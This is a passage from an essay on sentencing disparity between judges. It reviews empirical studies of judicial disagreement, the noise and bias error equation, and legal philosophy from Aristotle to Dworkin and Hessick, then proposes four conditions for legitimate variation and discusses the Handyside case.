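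Another argument is that discretion leaves room for prejudice. A judge who dislikes a defendant's race or accent can hide this more easily when giving an unexplained number than when applying published weights. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) reports that in 1971 the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, argued that racial discrimination in sentencing could end only if judges and parole boards had less discretion. The later evidence is less clear. A literature review by the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes a study of the federal guidelines that found smaller racial disparities in periods when judges had more discretion. Rules can also be biased, and if every judge shared the same prejudice, their sentences might hardly vary.

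The complaint that a person's outcome depends on which judge they happen to get is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any judge having a bad motive. Its strength in practice depends on how much outcomes differ between judges.

### The same case before different judges

The most direct way to find out how much judges disagree is to give many of them the same case. Yang reports that in a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, one federal judge would have sentenced a defendant to three years and another would have sentenced the same defendant to 20. But comparing the two most extreme judges in a group shows little about how far judges usually disagree.

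A better measure comes from a 1981 study in which Brian Forst and Charles Wellford sent hypothetical cases of bank robbery and fraud to 264 federal judges. According to Grunwald's *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* (2015), the robbery cases drew an average sentence of 8.7 years with a standard deviation of 5.2 years, and the fraud cases an average of 5.2 years with a standard deviation of 3.3. If the robbery sentences followed a bell curve, about a third of them would be below 3.5 years or above 13.9.

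Clancy, Wellford and colleagues analyzed what appears to be the same survey. Interviewers visited the judges in late 1979 and showed each judge 16 cases, with seven facts about each case. In one, an accomplice aged 18 to 24 with no record had pleaded guilty to a bank robbery that took less than $1,000 and left a victim seriously injured. The researchers used extreme values for each fact, such as no arrests or a dozen, and balanced them across the cases to separate the effect of each fact.

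Among the 208 judges in the analysis, the facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms. Another 21% came from some judges being harsher overall than others. About 23% came from judges reacting differently to particular facts, as when one judge treated fraud much more leniently than robbery and another did not. Together, differences between judges explained about 44% of the variation, almost as much as differences between cases. These shares depend on the mix of cases, and differences between judges would have explained a smaller share if the cases had ranged from trespass to murder.

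The judges also disagreed about what a sentence was for. Of the 101 who gave their main goal for the young accomplice, 39% wanted to deter other people, 25% wanted to rehabilitate him and 18% wanted to deter him himself. In about half of the 16 cases, judges who aimed to keep the offender off the streets gave significantly longer terms, and those who aimed to rehabilitate gave shorter ones. They named their goals after choosing their sentences, so some may have been rationalizing. But much of this disagreement looks like a real difference in values rather than carelessness, and such differences can sometimes justify different answers. Frankel's complaint still applies, because the law had left the purpose of sentencing open and each judge was deciding it for a single defendant.

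In studies that use hypothetical cases, nobody goes to prison, and a judge given only seven facts may imagine the rest. Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel avoided most of this problem in 1975 by studying councils in New York and Chicago where judges advised one another on real cases after reading full reports on the defendants. Grunwald reports that two judges on the same council differed on average by between a third and a half of the mean sentence, so the disagreement is clearly not just a product of sparse case descriptions.

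### Real cases and random assignment

Most federal courts assign criminal cases to judges largely at random. Over many cases, the judges in a courthouse should therefore receive about the same mix of defendants and facts, including facts that nobody recorded. If one judge's sentences are longer on average by more than chance would produce, differences between the cases can't explain it.

Yang linked more than 600,000 federal cases from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who decided them. She tested whether courthouses assigned cases to judges at random by checking whether defendants' age, sex, race, education and number of dependents differed from judge to judge. She dropped the courthouses that failed this test, which left 270,334 cases in 163 courthouses.

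Yang measured how much judges in the same courthouse differed from its average, after controlling for the recorded facts. The table's two middle columns show how much more prison time a defendant gets from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average. The last column shows how much more likely a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average is to sentence below the guideline range, excluding reductions that prosecutors requested because the defendant helped them.

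| Period | Guidelines | All prison sentences | No mandatory minimum charged | Below the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 to Apr 2003 | Binding | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to Jan 2005 | Binding, stricter appeals | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| Jan 2005 to Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| Dec 2007 to Sep 2009 | Advisory, looser appeals | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

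Yang concludes that disparities between judges doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Disparities did rise from 2.6 to 5.3 months, but about half of the increase came before that decision, when the guidelines bound judges more tightly than ever. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the disparity in the last period is barely higher than in 2003 to 2005. The differences between judges in going below the range, shown in the last column, are better evidence that discretion mattered. They were smallest when appeal courts were strictest and more than doubled once the rules loosened.

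Prosecutors may be responsible for some of what looks like disagreement between judges. Leaving out cases with mandatory minimums cuts the spread in sentence length by 20% to almost 50%, depending on the period. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), the published version of the study, finds that prosecutors appear to decide when to charge a mandatory minimum partly based on which judge has the case. A tool that compared only judges would count any effect of prosecutors' choices as disagreement between judges.

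A 2010 study of ten Boston judges by Ryan Scott had found a larger increase. Grunwald used Scott's data to calculate how far the judges' average sentences were from the overall mean. The typical distance was 4.6 months before the guidelines became advisory, 6.2 months afterwards and 9.0 months after further decisions in 2007 loosened appellate review. Some of the judges continued to sentence below the guideline range in about 16% of cases, while others increased their rate to as much as 53%. Yang's figures are the better guide to the country as a whole, because Scott's study covered only ten judges, several of its statistical models fell short of significance, and Yang found that disparities grew more in Boston than in the average courthouse.

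Studies that rely on random assignment can understate how much judges disagree, because they compare judges' average sentences. This may be why the effect they find, a few extra months, seems small next to the disagreement over hypothetical cases. Suppose one judge gives every thief 6 months and every robber 60, while another gives thieves 12 months and robbers 54. With equal numbers of each crime, both judges average 33 months, although they disagree by 6 months about every defendant. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, call the differences that such studies detect the "tip of the iceberg".

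TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University, compared judges' median sentences within 159 courthouses from 2016 onward in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*. In five courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were more than 60 months apart, while in seven all the judges had the same median. Some judges had sentenced as few as 50 people, so chance must account for part of the larger gaps. Judges with identical medians may also still disagree about many cases, like the two judges who both average 33 months.

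### Why unexplained does not mean unwarranted

Many studies lack random assignment of cases to judges, so researchers adjust for the facts in the record and treat the remaining variation as disparity. They can therefore mistake the effect of missing facts, like those behind the flagged bail decisions in Texas, for disparity.

Suppose every judge in a state gives burglars 18 months, or 12 if they returned the stolen goods before their arrest. Half the burglars returned the goods, but the database doesn't record this. The judges agree perfectly, yet a researcher will find unexplained variation in sentences, with a standard deviation of 3 months. If a new guideline then forbids the shorter sentence, every burglar will get 18 months and the variation will vanish. The guideline will have removed a difference that the judges had good reason to make, but the researcher will report that it eliminated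 disparity.

In 1994, Lisa Stolzenberg and Stewart D'Alessio used four recorded facts about each case to estimate that Minnesota's guidelines had cut unexplained disparity by roughly 60%. Some of that reduction was probably real, but nobody can tell how much. Grunwald points out that this kind of measure is especially sensitive to missing facts, because any missing fact that affects sentences inflates the unexplained disparity. By contrast, a missing fact distorts an estimate of the effect of race only when it is more common in one group than another.

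Recording more facts does not always solve the problem, because judges themselves decide some of them. Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, give the example of remorse. If two groups of defendants are equally sorry, but a judge believes 60% of the first and only 20% of the second, and takes 4 months off for remorse, the second group's sentences will be 1.6 months longer on average. A researcher who compares only defendants with the same recorded remorse will find no gap, because the judge's prejudice has already affected who was recorded as remorseful. But leaving remorse out of the comparison would be wrong if one group really was more remorseful.

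Pina-Sánchez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much the estimate changes with the choice of facts. When they did this for US drug-trafficking cases, the disparity against Black defendants was fairly consistent across models, but the results for Hispanic defendants were inconclusive.

Random assignment avoids most of these problems in comparisons of two judges in one courthouse. It can't show whether differences between regions are warranted, because no court assigns defendants to regions at random.

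### Bias, noise and the error equation

Disagreement between judges also implies error, at least if each case has one right answer. If one judge would give a robber three years and another would give the same robber eight, they can't both be right. Their mistakes don't cancel out either, because giving one robber too short a sentence doesn't help another whose sentence is too long.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein put this argument in mathematical form in their book *Noise* (2021). Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments that should agree, while bias is an average error in one direction. The error equation combines them:

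mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, and bias is the distance between their average and the right answer. Suppose the right sentence is 24 months and three judges give 20, 30 and 40. Their errors are −4, 6 and 16 months, and the mean of their squares is about 103. The average sentence is 30 months, so the bias is 6 months. That mean is the sum of the squared bias, which is 36, and the squared noise, which is about 67.

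If all three judges gave 30 months, the noise would disappear and the error would fall from 103 to 36. The noise term doesn't depend on the correct sentence, so a court can measure and reduce noise without first agreeing on what that sentence is. This makes the equation attractive to people who build consistency tools. But removing noise is only certain to reduce the error if the average sentence stays the same. If the judges all copied the harshest of the three and gave 40 months, they would be perfectly consistent and the error would rise to 256.

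### How much bias is less noise worth?

Guidelines usually change the average judgment, because judges who follow them must ignore some facts. Justice Harry Blackmun thought this made consistency and fairness incompatible, and wrote in a 1994 death penalty case that "a step toward consistency is a step away from fairness".

Grunwald tested this claim by simulation. In the main example, every case deserves a sentence of 8 years. Before the guidelines, judges' sentences follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 years and a standard deviation of 6 years. Grunwald drew thousands of sentences from this curve, changed any negative ones to zero and measured their average distance from 8 years. Grunwald then repeated this for guidelines that raised the mean by up to 50% and cut the standard deviation by up to 35%, in steps of 1%.

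A 10% cut in the standard deviation offset a bias of as much as 28%, enough to push the average sentence above 10 years. A 20% cut offset a bias of 40%. The same two cuts offset biases of 20% and 28% when the standard deviation started at 4 years, and 10% and 15% when it started at 2 years. Guidelines therefore help less where judges already largely agree, and Grunwald suggests that commissions concentrate on the crimes where judges disagree most.

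The error equation explains most of this. A 10% cut in the standard deviation reduces its square by 19%, so the bias can grow to √0.19, or about 0.44, of the original standard deviation before the total error returns to its original level. For a standard deviation of 4 years, that is 1.7 years, or 22% of the 8-year sentence. Grunwald's 20% is slightly different mainly because the simulation measured error as plain distances rather than squares. Because the result is largely arithmetic, it shows that a small bias can be worth accepting in exchange for less variation, but not that the bias of any real guideline is small.

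Grunwald found no research on how large that bias usually is, but one of the article's examples suggests it could be substantial. Suppose judges used to take two years off a robber's sentence when the gun was unloaded, and a guideline stops them. On an 8-year sentence, that is a bias of 25%. If sentences have a standard deviation of 4 years, reducing it by 10% would not offset the bias, but reducing it by 20% would.

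The size of the reduction is uncertain too. Grunwald took it from studies of judges' averages, which show only part of the disagreement about individual cases. One of these studies found that differences between judges doubled in two of three federal districts after the guidelines took effect. The main example also starts with a standard deviation equal to 75% of the average sentence, while the best surveys of judges found between 30% and about 60%.

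Some of the assumptions favor Blackmun, such as that judges were exactly right on average before the guidelines. They probably were not, and if they were too lenient, a guideline that raised sentences might reduce bias. Other assumptions favor the guidelines, such as that a sentence two years too long is no worse than one two years too short, which the main results assume. When Grunwald instead assumed that the unfairness of excessive sentences grows with the square of the excess, a 10% cut in scatter made up for a bias of only 11% in the main example, and only 5% when judges already largely agreed.

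### Two places with two right answers

Both the equation and the simulation assume a single right sentence for each kind of case. Suppose instead that two counties have the authority to set their own priorities, and that the right sentence for the same burglary differs between them. The judges in each county are right on average for that county, with a standard deviation of 12 months, so the mean squared error in each is 12², or 144.

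A reformer now gives both counties one standard, halfway between the two right sentences, and the standard deviation falls to 8 months. If the right sentences are d months apart, each county's average is now wrong by d/2, and the error is:

8² + (d/2)² = 64 + d²/4

The shared standard reduces the error below 144 only if the right sentences are less than about 18 months apart. The error falls to 89 when they are 10 months apart but rises to 208 when they are 24 months apart. Separate local standards that also cut the standard deviation to 8 months would reduce the error to 64 in either case.

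A reformer who believed in a single right sentence would not notice the harm from the shared standard. If two counties' right sentences are 24 months apart and the reformer measures from the midpoint, the mean squared error starts at 288. Variation between judges contributes 144, and the legitimate difference between the counties, which the reformer counts as a mistake, contributes the other 144. The shared standard appears to cut the total to 64, a fall of more than three-quarters. Measured against each county's own right sentence, however, the error rises by 44%, from 144 to 208.

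The harm can also fall mostly on the smaller place. Suppose one county has 90% of the cases, the right sentences in the two counties are 20 months apart, and the shared standard is the average over all cases. The standard is then 2 months off in the large county and 18 months off in the small one. Across all cases, the mean squared error falls from 144 to 100, which looks like a success, but in the small county it rises from 144 to 388.

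## When may two decision-makers rightly reach different answers?

The calculation about two counties relied on the assumption that the right sentence for the same burglary could differ between them. Philosophers of law disagree about whether it can, and not all of those who think it can would also allow two judges in the same courthouse to differ.

### Correcting a general rule

Aristotle gave an early account of why a judge might properly depart from a rule. He wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that every law is general, but that for some matters no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers write for the usual case, knowing that their rule will sometimes go wrong. When it does, the judge should decide as the lawmakers would have if they had known the facts. Aristotle called this correction *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders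 on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone.

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle gives the example of a law that forbids wounding with iron. The lawmakers can't list every size and kind of iron object, so a man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring breaks the words of the law. But he hasn't committed the wrong the lawmakers had in mind, so it is equitable to spare him.

This theory justifies different results for two defendants who broke the same rule, but it gives much less support to two judges who disagree about one defendant. Both judges are trying to work out what the lawmakers would have said about the ring, and if the lawmakers would have had a clear view, one of the judges is mistaken. Aristotle also wanted laws to leave judges as little to decide as possible, because lawmakers have time to deliberate, while judges decide quickly and often know the parties as friends or enemies.

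According to *Constitutional Law and Equality*, a chapter in a companion to legal philosophy, Aristotle was less interested in the idea that all people are equal than in proportional equality, or treating likes alike. In the *Politics*, he argues that the best flutes should go to the best players, not those of the noblest birth, because flutes are for playing. By the same reasoning, a difference between two thieves should affect their sentences only if it is relevant to the purpose of sentencing.

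### When the rules run out

Aristotle's judge fills a gap in the law by asking what the lawmakers would have wanted. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that lawmakers often hadn't wanted anything in particular. He argued this to a group of Harvard law professors in November 1956 and wrote it up as an essay, *Discretion*, first published in 2013. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes finding copies in two of the professors' papers.

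Hart argues that no legal system can do without discretion, because lawmakers have imperfect information about the future and an imperfect understanding of their own aims. He later illustrated both in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The people who wrote it were thinking of cars and buses. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, nobody has yet decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the child's fun. A judge who rules on the toy car has to make that choice, and makes a small amount of new law by doing so.

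Two judges could disagree about the toy car without either misreading the rule. Such cases call for discretion, which Hart, as Shaw explains, placed between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. A judge who decides on a "whim" isn't exercising discretion, while one who appeals to rational principles is acting consistently with the rule of law.

Dajović notes in *Hart's judicial discretion revisited* that Hart recognized two main types of discretion, express and tacit. Bob's theft of the phone from the jacket involves both. China's criminal code expressly gives judges a sentencing range of up to three years for such thefts. The discretion over whether the customer "carried" the phone is tacit, because a judge who decides this appears only to be interpreting a word.

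Hart's theory is better at ruling out bad methods than at limiting how far apart two results may be. If one judge gave Bob six months and another gave him thirty months, each after careful reasoning from sensible principles, both would pass a test of method. To treat the two-year gap as unacceptable, a system also needs a standard for results.

### One right answer

Ronald Dworkin thought people use the word "discretion" too loosely. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), he imagines a lieutenant who orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because he must use judgment to decide which men are the most experienced. If the lieutenant had told him to take any five men, he would have discretion in the strong sense, because the order would set no standard for the choice. Dworkin also describes a second weak sense, in which an official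 has discretion because nobody can overturn the official's decision.

If two sergeants are ordered to pick the five most experienced men from the same group and they choose differently, they can't both be right, barring ties. If they may pick any five, both can be right, although a sergeant who chose out of spite would still deserve criticism. Dworkin called the freedom in the second case strong discretion, and he denied that judges have it when they decide what people's legal rights are. He accepted that judges have discretion in two weaker senses, since applying the law can take judgment and some of their decisions are final.

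His evidence includes *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a man who murdered his grandfather and wanted to inherit under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The majority refused him the inheritance on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs, and a dissenting judge would have enforced the will. Both sides argued about what the law already required, and neither said that the law gave no answer and left the court free to choose.

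Dworkin extended the argument in his 1975 article *Hard Cases*. Bar and Bench's *Dworkin's Hard Cases and Hart's lost essay* gives his definition of a hard case as one that neither statute nor precedent clearly decides. He objected that a judge who invents a rule for such a case punishes the loser for breaking a duty that didn't exist at the time. Hart answered, in a postscript published after his death, that in a truly open case the loser had no settled law to rely on. The objection is even weaker in sentencing, where a thief facing up to three years can't complain of having had no warning that nine months was possible.

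Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and skill, who finds the set of principles that best fits and justifies the whole body of law. Ordinary judges attempt the same task and often reach different conclusions. In Dworkin's view, when two conscientious judges differ, at most one of them is right, though both may have done their duty. He never claimed that anyone could prove which answer was right.

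It is easier to believe that there is one right answer about an inheritance than about a prison term. The grandson either inherits or doesn't. But a judge who can impose up to three years in prison has dozens of terms to choose from, and it's hard to see how any set of principles behind the criminal code could show that seven months was right for Bob and eight was wrong. If the right answer is a range, such as six to nine months, as a defender of right answers might say, then a judge choosing within it would have something close to strong discretion.

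Another of Dworkin's arguments about differences between decisions doesn't depend on there being a single right answer. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he asks why a country divided over abortion shouldn't compromise by making it a crime only for women born in even-numbered years. Each side would get part of what it wanted. People who thought any ban unjust should even prefer this law to a complete ban, since it would wrong fewer women. Yet almost everyone would reject it. No principle could explain why a woman's birth year should decide whether she is a criminal. Dworkin calls such compromises "checkerboard" laws and says they violate integrity, the ideal of a community that acts on one coherent set of principles.

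Disparity between judges looks uncomfortably similar to a legislative compromise that treats people differently by birth year, because which judge a defendant draws is just as irrelevant to how they should be treated. No legislature chose this disparity, but that doesn't make the defendant any better off.

According to Dworkin, integrity applies only within a political community, so it doesn't require two countries to punish theft alike. It requires Region A and Region G to do so only if they count as one community for this purpose. China's single criminal code is a reason to treat them as one, but its provincial thresholds for theft are a reason to treat them as separate.

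### Values with no common scale

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that if basic values really conflict, as value pluralism holds, then no society could fully realize all of them, even in theory. A sentencing commission's guidelines, however well written, will give up some of one value to get more of another.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more exact account of choices between such values in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. For example, a judge might be unable to rank six months and nine months in prison for Bob, and the prison might then add a training course to the shorter sentence. If the two sentences had been equally good, the course would make the shorter one better. But the judge may well think the course improves the six-month sentence and still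 be unable to say that it is now better than nine months, which means the original sentences weren't equally good.

The test isn't decisive, because the judge may simply be unsure. People often can't rank things that do have a ranking, such as the heights of two distant hills, and making one hill slightly taller wouldn't settle the question for them. A better map would resolve that uncertainty, but no one has described the evidence that would show how many weeks of mercy a given amount of public security is worth.

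Raz thinks that when options are incommensurable, reason permits either and leaves the choice to the person's will. This is an attractive account of how people choose careers, since they live with what they choose, but a judge chooses for someone else. Incommensurability can show that neither sentence is unreasonable, but Bob may still fairly ask why this judge's will should decide how he spends three months of his life when another judge's would have decided differently.

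John Rawls explained disagreement without relying on any theory of value. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he lists the "burdens of judgment", the reasons sincere and reasonable people still disagree. The evidence can be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Most concepts are vague at the edges, as "carried" is, and people's whole experience of life affects how they judge. The federal judges who disagreed about whether to deter or rehabilitate the same young bank robber fit this description well.

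Rawls thought that the use of state power should rest on reasons that citizens with different outlooks could all accept, and that supreme court judges may not invoke their personal morality. A judge who gave Bob a light sentence out of a religious belief in forgiveness would therefore be acting improperly, even though the belief might be reasonable. The same sentence would be easier to defend if the judge could point to a purpose that the law recognizes, such as rehabilitation.

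### Is "treat like cases alike" an empty rule?

Hardly anyone objects to treating like cases alike, so the demand for consistency seems to need no defense. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that nobody objects because the principle has no content.

Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so "alike" must mean alike in the ways that matter, and some other standard has to determine what those are. Suppose a rule gives six months to a first-time thief who steals a phone worth 4,000 yuan. If Alice and Bob each steal such a phone and neither has a record, the rule makes them alike. But it also determines each sentence. Bob gets six months because he meets the rule's conditions, and he would get six months if Alice had never existed. Westen concludes that equality is superfluous once the standard is in place. He thought the word also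 caused confusion and wanted lawyers to stop using it.

Critics replied that he had shown only that equality is insufficient by itself, which few people had doubted. An official who treats two people differently owes them a reason, and the idea of equality expresses that duty. Without it, an official might see no need to compare the two cases.

Peters agreed with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology, since it amounts to saying that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. But he identified another, non-tautological principle, under which the way one person was treated is itself a reason to treat the next person the same way. Alice's six-month sentence would then count in favor of giving Bob six months, in addition to any reasons in the criminal code.

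That principle gives odd results when the first decision was a mistake. If Alice's judge misread the law and gave her too light a sentence, it isn't obvious that Bob should benefit from the error. If her sentence was too harsh, the principle would give a judge some reason to be too harsh with Bob as well.

The principle is more appealing where the law permits several answers. Westen's argument works best when the standard fixes the result, as the imaginary rule about phones does. China's code permits either six months or nine, so something else must guide the choice, and the sentence another judge gave a similar thief is a natural candidate. Westen could reply that this only adds a further standard, that later judges should follow earlier ones where the law is open. That seems right, but whether courts should adopt that standard is still a real question, and people who value consistency are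 usually arguing that they should.

### Equal outcomes and the power to decide

Richard Bierschbach and Stephanos Bibas argued in 2016 that American sentencing law had adopted one contestable idea of equality as if it were the only one. Under that idea, offenders with the same crime and record should get sentences of the same length. Bierschbach and Bibas say this favors deterrence and keeping offenders off the streets, though it looks neutral because officials can compare sentence lengths without agreeing on why they punish. A table can account for drug weights and earlier convictions, but remorse, apology and reconciliation depend on someone's judgment of a particular person.

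Some commissions include remorse in their guidelines, but judges would still differ about who was sincere. A commission determined to equalize outcomes would be tempted to replace remorse with something easier to check, such as an early guilty plea. So outcome-based equality strongly tends to produce the bias that Bierschbach and Bibas describe, though not inevitably.

Bierschbach and Bibas also argue that equalizing outcomes moves power to central institutions. Legislatures and commissions write the rules, and prosecutors decide which rules to invoke by choosing the charge, while judges and local communities lose influence. Americans often praise local variation in other areas of policy, and Bierschbach and Bibas see no reason to assume it is a defect in punishment.

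Their alternative is procedural, giving defendants equal opportunities to argue for a better result, even if the results then differ. They even say that lotteries and dice rolls can be consistent with what Rawls called pure procedural justice, where any result of a fair procedure is fair. Rawls's example was gambling, where nobody deserves a particular result beforehand. He treated criminal trials differently because they have an independent standard for the right result. The guilty should be convicted and the innocent acquitted, and the procedure is only an imperfect way to achieve that. If a thief can deserve a certain punishment, sentencing is much more like a trial than a bet.

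In *What's Wrong with Sentencing Equality?*, a sympathetic reply to Bierschbach and Bibas, the former public defender Josh Bowers (2016) argues that they blame the wrong principle. In his view, American sentencing is driven by legality, the demand that precise rules define crimes and punishments in advance. Lawyers value legality because criminal punishment is so severe, and they have come to want predictable results more than equal ones.

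Bowers distinguishes three conceptions of equality. Two people might be caught with the same weight of heroin, one a courier working off a debt and the other the organizer. Formal equality gives them the same number of years, because the law sets sentences by weight. Equitable equality gives the courier a shorter sentence, because the two are not equally to blame. Procedural equality gives both the same chance to tell their stories, whatever their sentences turn out to be. Bowers favors the equitable kind, which he connects to Aristotle's *epieikeia*. On this view, a judge who looks closely at each defendant preserves equality, because the resulting differences in sentencing reflect differences in blame that the formal rule hid.

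He adds that mandatory rules shift discretion to prosecutors, who work in private and have an interest in the result. Evidence supports this concern, showing that federal prosecutors consider which judge has the case when deciding whether to charge a mandatory minimum.

Bowers persuasively explains why one judge should treat the courier and the organizer differently, but it doesn't follow that two judges who both heard the courier's whole story would agree about it. In the sentencing councils in New York and Chicago, judges disagreed widely even after reading full reports, which suggests that they often wouldn't. More detail can expose differences between defendants, as Bowers says, but it can also give judges more to disagree about.

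### Individual judges and communities

Much of Bierschbach and Bibas's argument concerns communities. A town that has suffered a wave of burglaries may reasonably want to punish burglars more severely than its neighbor does. The town's policy applies to everyone convicted there, and residents can learn what it is, argue about it and vote for someone who will change it.

But an argument from local self-government doesn't entitle individual judges to follow their own theories of punishment. If one judge in a courthouse believes in deterrence and another in rehabilitation, the community has chosen neither policy, and a defendant can't know which will apply until the clerk assigns the case. The argument may even count against letting judges follow their own theories, since a judge who ignores the town's priorities frustrates local choice just as a distant commission would.

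Hessick's *Equality and Justice* (2025) defends individual judges more directly. The essay responds to the legal scholar Dan Markel, who held that equal justice requires substantially similar punishments for similar offenders who commit similar crimes. In an unfinished manuscript, Markel argued that a sentencing system is unconstitutional if it combines wide ranges, few standards, no duty to give reasons and no meaningful review.

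Hessick treats the dispute as an instance of the choice between rules and standards. A state can set a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, or it can forbid driving at an unreasonable speed for the traffic and weather. The rule is clear and easy to apply but catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. The standard fits each case better but is less clear and more open to biased enforcement. Standards work best where many facts matter and seldom recur in the same combination, as in sentencing. Stephen Breyer, the federal guidelines' main author, himself wrote that the number of possibly relevant distinctions "is endless".

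Hessick therefore thinks that anyone who wants punishment to match what offenders deserve should put proportionality ahead of uniformity. She agrees with Markel that judges should give reasons and that higher courts should review their sentences. Australia, New Zealand and Ireland have relied on such review, and their appeal courts have developed law on which factors count and sometimes on the usual range of sentences. Sentences there still vary from judge to judge within limits.

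Hessick also cites Russell Covey's claim that any gain in uniformity must reduce proportionality, which is too strong. If a tired judge adds three months to Bob's sentence at the end of a long day, removing them makes sentencing both more uniform and more proportionate. The trade-off arises when a rule forces judges to ignore something relevant. Desert also cannot justify all the variation that Hessick tolerates. When two judges would give the same thief different sentences on the same facts, both sentences can be proportionate only if desert sets a range rather than a single correct sentence.

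Her argument gives individual judges some latitude in weighing the facts of a case. It gives weaker support to a judge who applies a personal view of what prison is for to everyone. Even then, disagreement can be useful for a while, because judges who try different approaches to a new problem and explain their reasons give an appeal court options to choose between. Once the court has chosen, a judge who keeps using an approach it rejected needs a better reason than personal conviction.

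### Four conditions for legitimate variation

None of these writers offers a complete test, but their arguments can be combined into four conditions for legitimate variation:

1. The decision-maker has the authority to differ, from the law or from a community entitled to decide the matter.
2. The reason for the difference is relevant to the purpose of the decision.
3. The decision-maker applies that reason evenly, to everyone within the scope of the authority.
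4. The difference respects basic rights.

Decision-makers need authority because Berlin and Raz's arguments can show that two answers are reasonable without showing who may choose between them. The condition about purpose follows Aristotle's argument that the best flutes should go to the best flute players, since flutes are for playing. The requirement to apply standards evenly is what remains of "treat like cases alike" after Westen's criticism, and it also excludes checkerboard laws. Basic rights need a separate condition because a reason can be relevant and still intolerable. For example, jailing a thief's family might deter theft very effectively, but it would violate the family's rights.

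The table applies the conditions to four possible explanations of why Bob got nine months and Alice got six.

| Explanation | Authority | Relevant reason | Even application | Basic rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob had stolen before and Alice had not | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other repeat thieves also get more | Respected |
| Region G's high court had told judges to be stricter about thefts in restaurants | Depends on national law | Yes, if such thefts are a real problem there | Yes, if its judges comply | Respected |
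| Bob's judge alone had decided to be stricter about them | Doubtful | Same as above | No, if colleagues do otherwise | Respected |
| Courts in Region G are harsher to people from other regions | No | No | Possibly | Violated |

The two explanations about restaurants rest on the same reason and lead to the same nine-month sentence, but they differ in who made the decision and how widely it applies. Comparing the sentences imposed would reveal neither difference. The judge acting alone could point out that the code lets judges, not regional courts, choose a sentence of up to three years. Hart's account of express discretion gives this argument some support. Dworkin would probably answer that the range calls for judgment, as the lieutenant's order does, and that judges must work out what the code's own purposes require rather than choose the purpose they prefer.

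A harsher view of restaurant theft might explain Bob's extra three months without explaining why his fine was four times Alice's. If he earned far more than she did, the larger fine could hurt him about as much as the smaller one hurt her, and a court could reasonably take that into account. If he earned less, the gap would be harder to defend. The summaries give neither income, so readers can't tell whether income explains the difference.

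Whether a judge meets the condition about even application depends largely on its scope. A judge who always adds three months for restaurant thefts is even-handed within one courtroom. If each courtroom counted as its own scope, almost any personal policy would pass, provided the judge stuck to it. The judge therefore can't choose the scope; whoever grants the authority has to set it. For Bob's sentence, that means asking whether national law gives the decision about restaurant thefts to the whole country, to Region G or to each judge.

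## How do legal systems separate permitted from forbidden variation?

Du Bois-Pedain (2017) points out in *In Defence of Substantial Sentencing Discretion* that the legitimate grounds for a sentence can differ between jurisdictions, and within one jurisdiction over time. A general definition of unwarranted disparity therefore can't settle who may decide what, and each legal system needs its own rules about who may vary, on what matter and within what limit.

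### Local morals under a common right

In 1971 the British publisher Richard Handyside was about to release *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for readers aged 12 to 18 that included a section on sex. Police seized hundreds of copies, and a London court convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the books destroyed. Handyside complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims that states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention protects freedom of expression but permits restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as protecting morals.

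The court ruled against him in 1976. It found no uniform conception of morals in the laws of Europe, and thought that national authorities were usually better placed than international judges to decide what morals required in their own countries. It therefore allowed each state a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room to judge for itself. This margin applies to both the legislature and the courts that apply its laws. The state must still pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means, and the European judges have the final say on whether it has done so.

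Handyside also argued from consistency, pointing out that the authorities in Northern Ireland, the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands had not prosecuted anyone over the book, and that translations circulated freely in most member states of the Council of Europe. The court answered that those authorities might have had good local reasons for not acting against the book, and that their leniency did not prove England's measures unnecessary. The Convention allows states to restrict speech on certain grounds but never requires them to, so a state does not have to justify permitting more than its neighbors. The court added that comparing the decisions of prosecutors and courts, "even in apparently similar circumstances", was not in principle its job.

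If a restriction can count as necessary even when most of Europe does without it, it is hard to know what could show that one is unnecessary. Judge Mosler, who dissented at the European Court of Human Rights, thought that "necessary" had a common European meaning and that the court had to check whether England had kept to it. The argument about local knowledge also assumes that the authorities speak for the people around them. Foster, in *Fifty years after Handyside*, says that the prosecution revealed much about the public morals of the British establishment at the time, which may not have been everyone's. According to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a publisher released the uncensored book in Britain in 2014.

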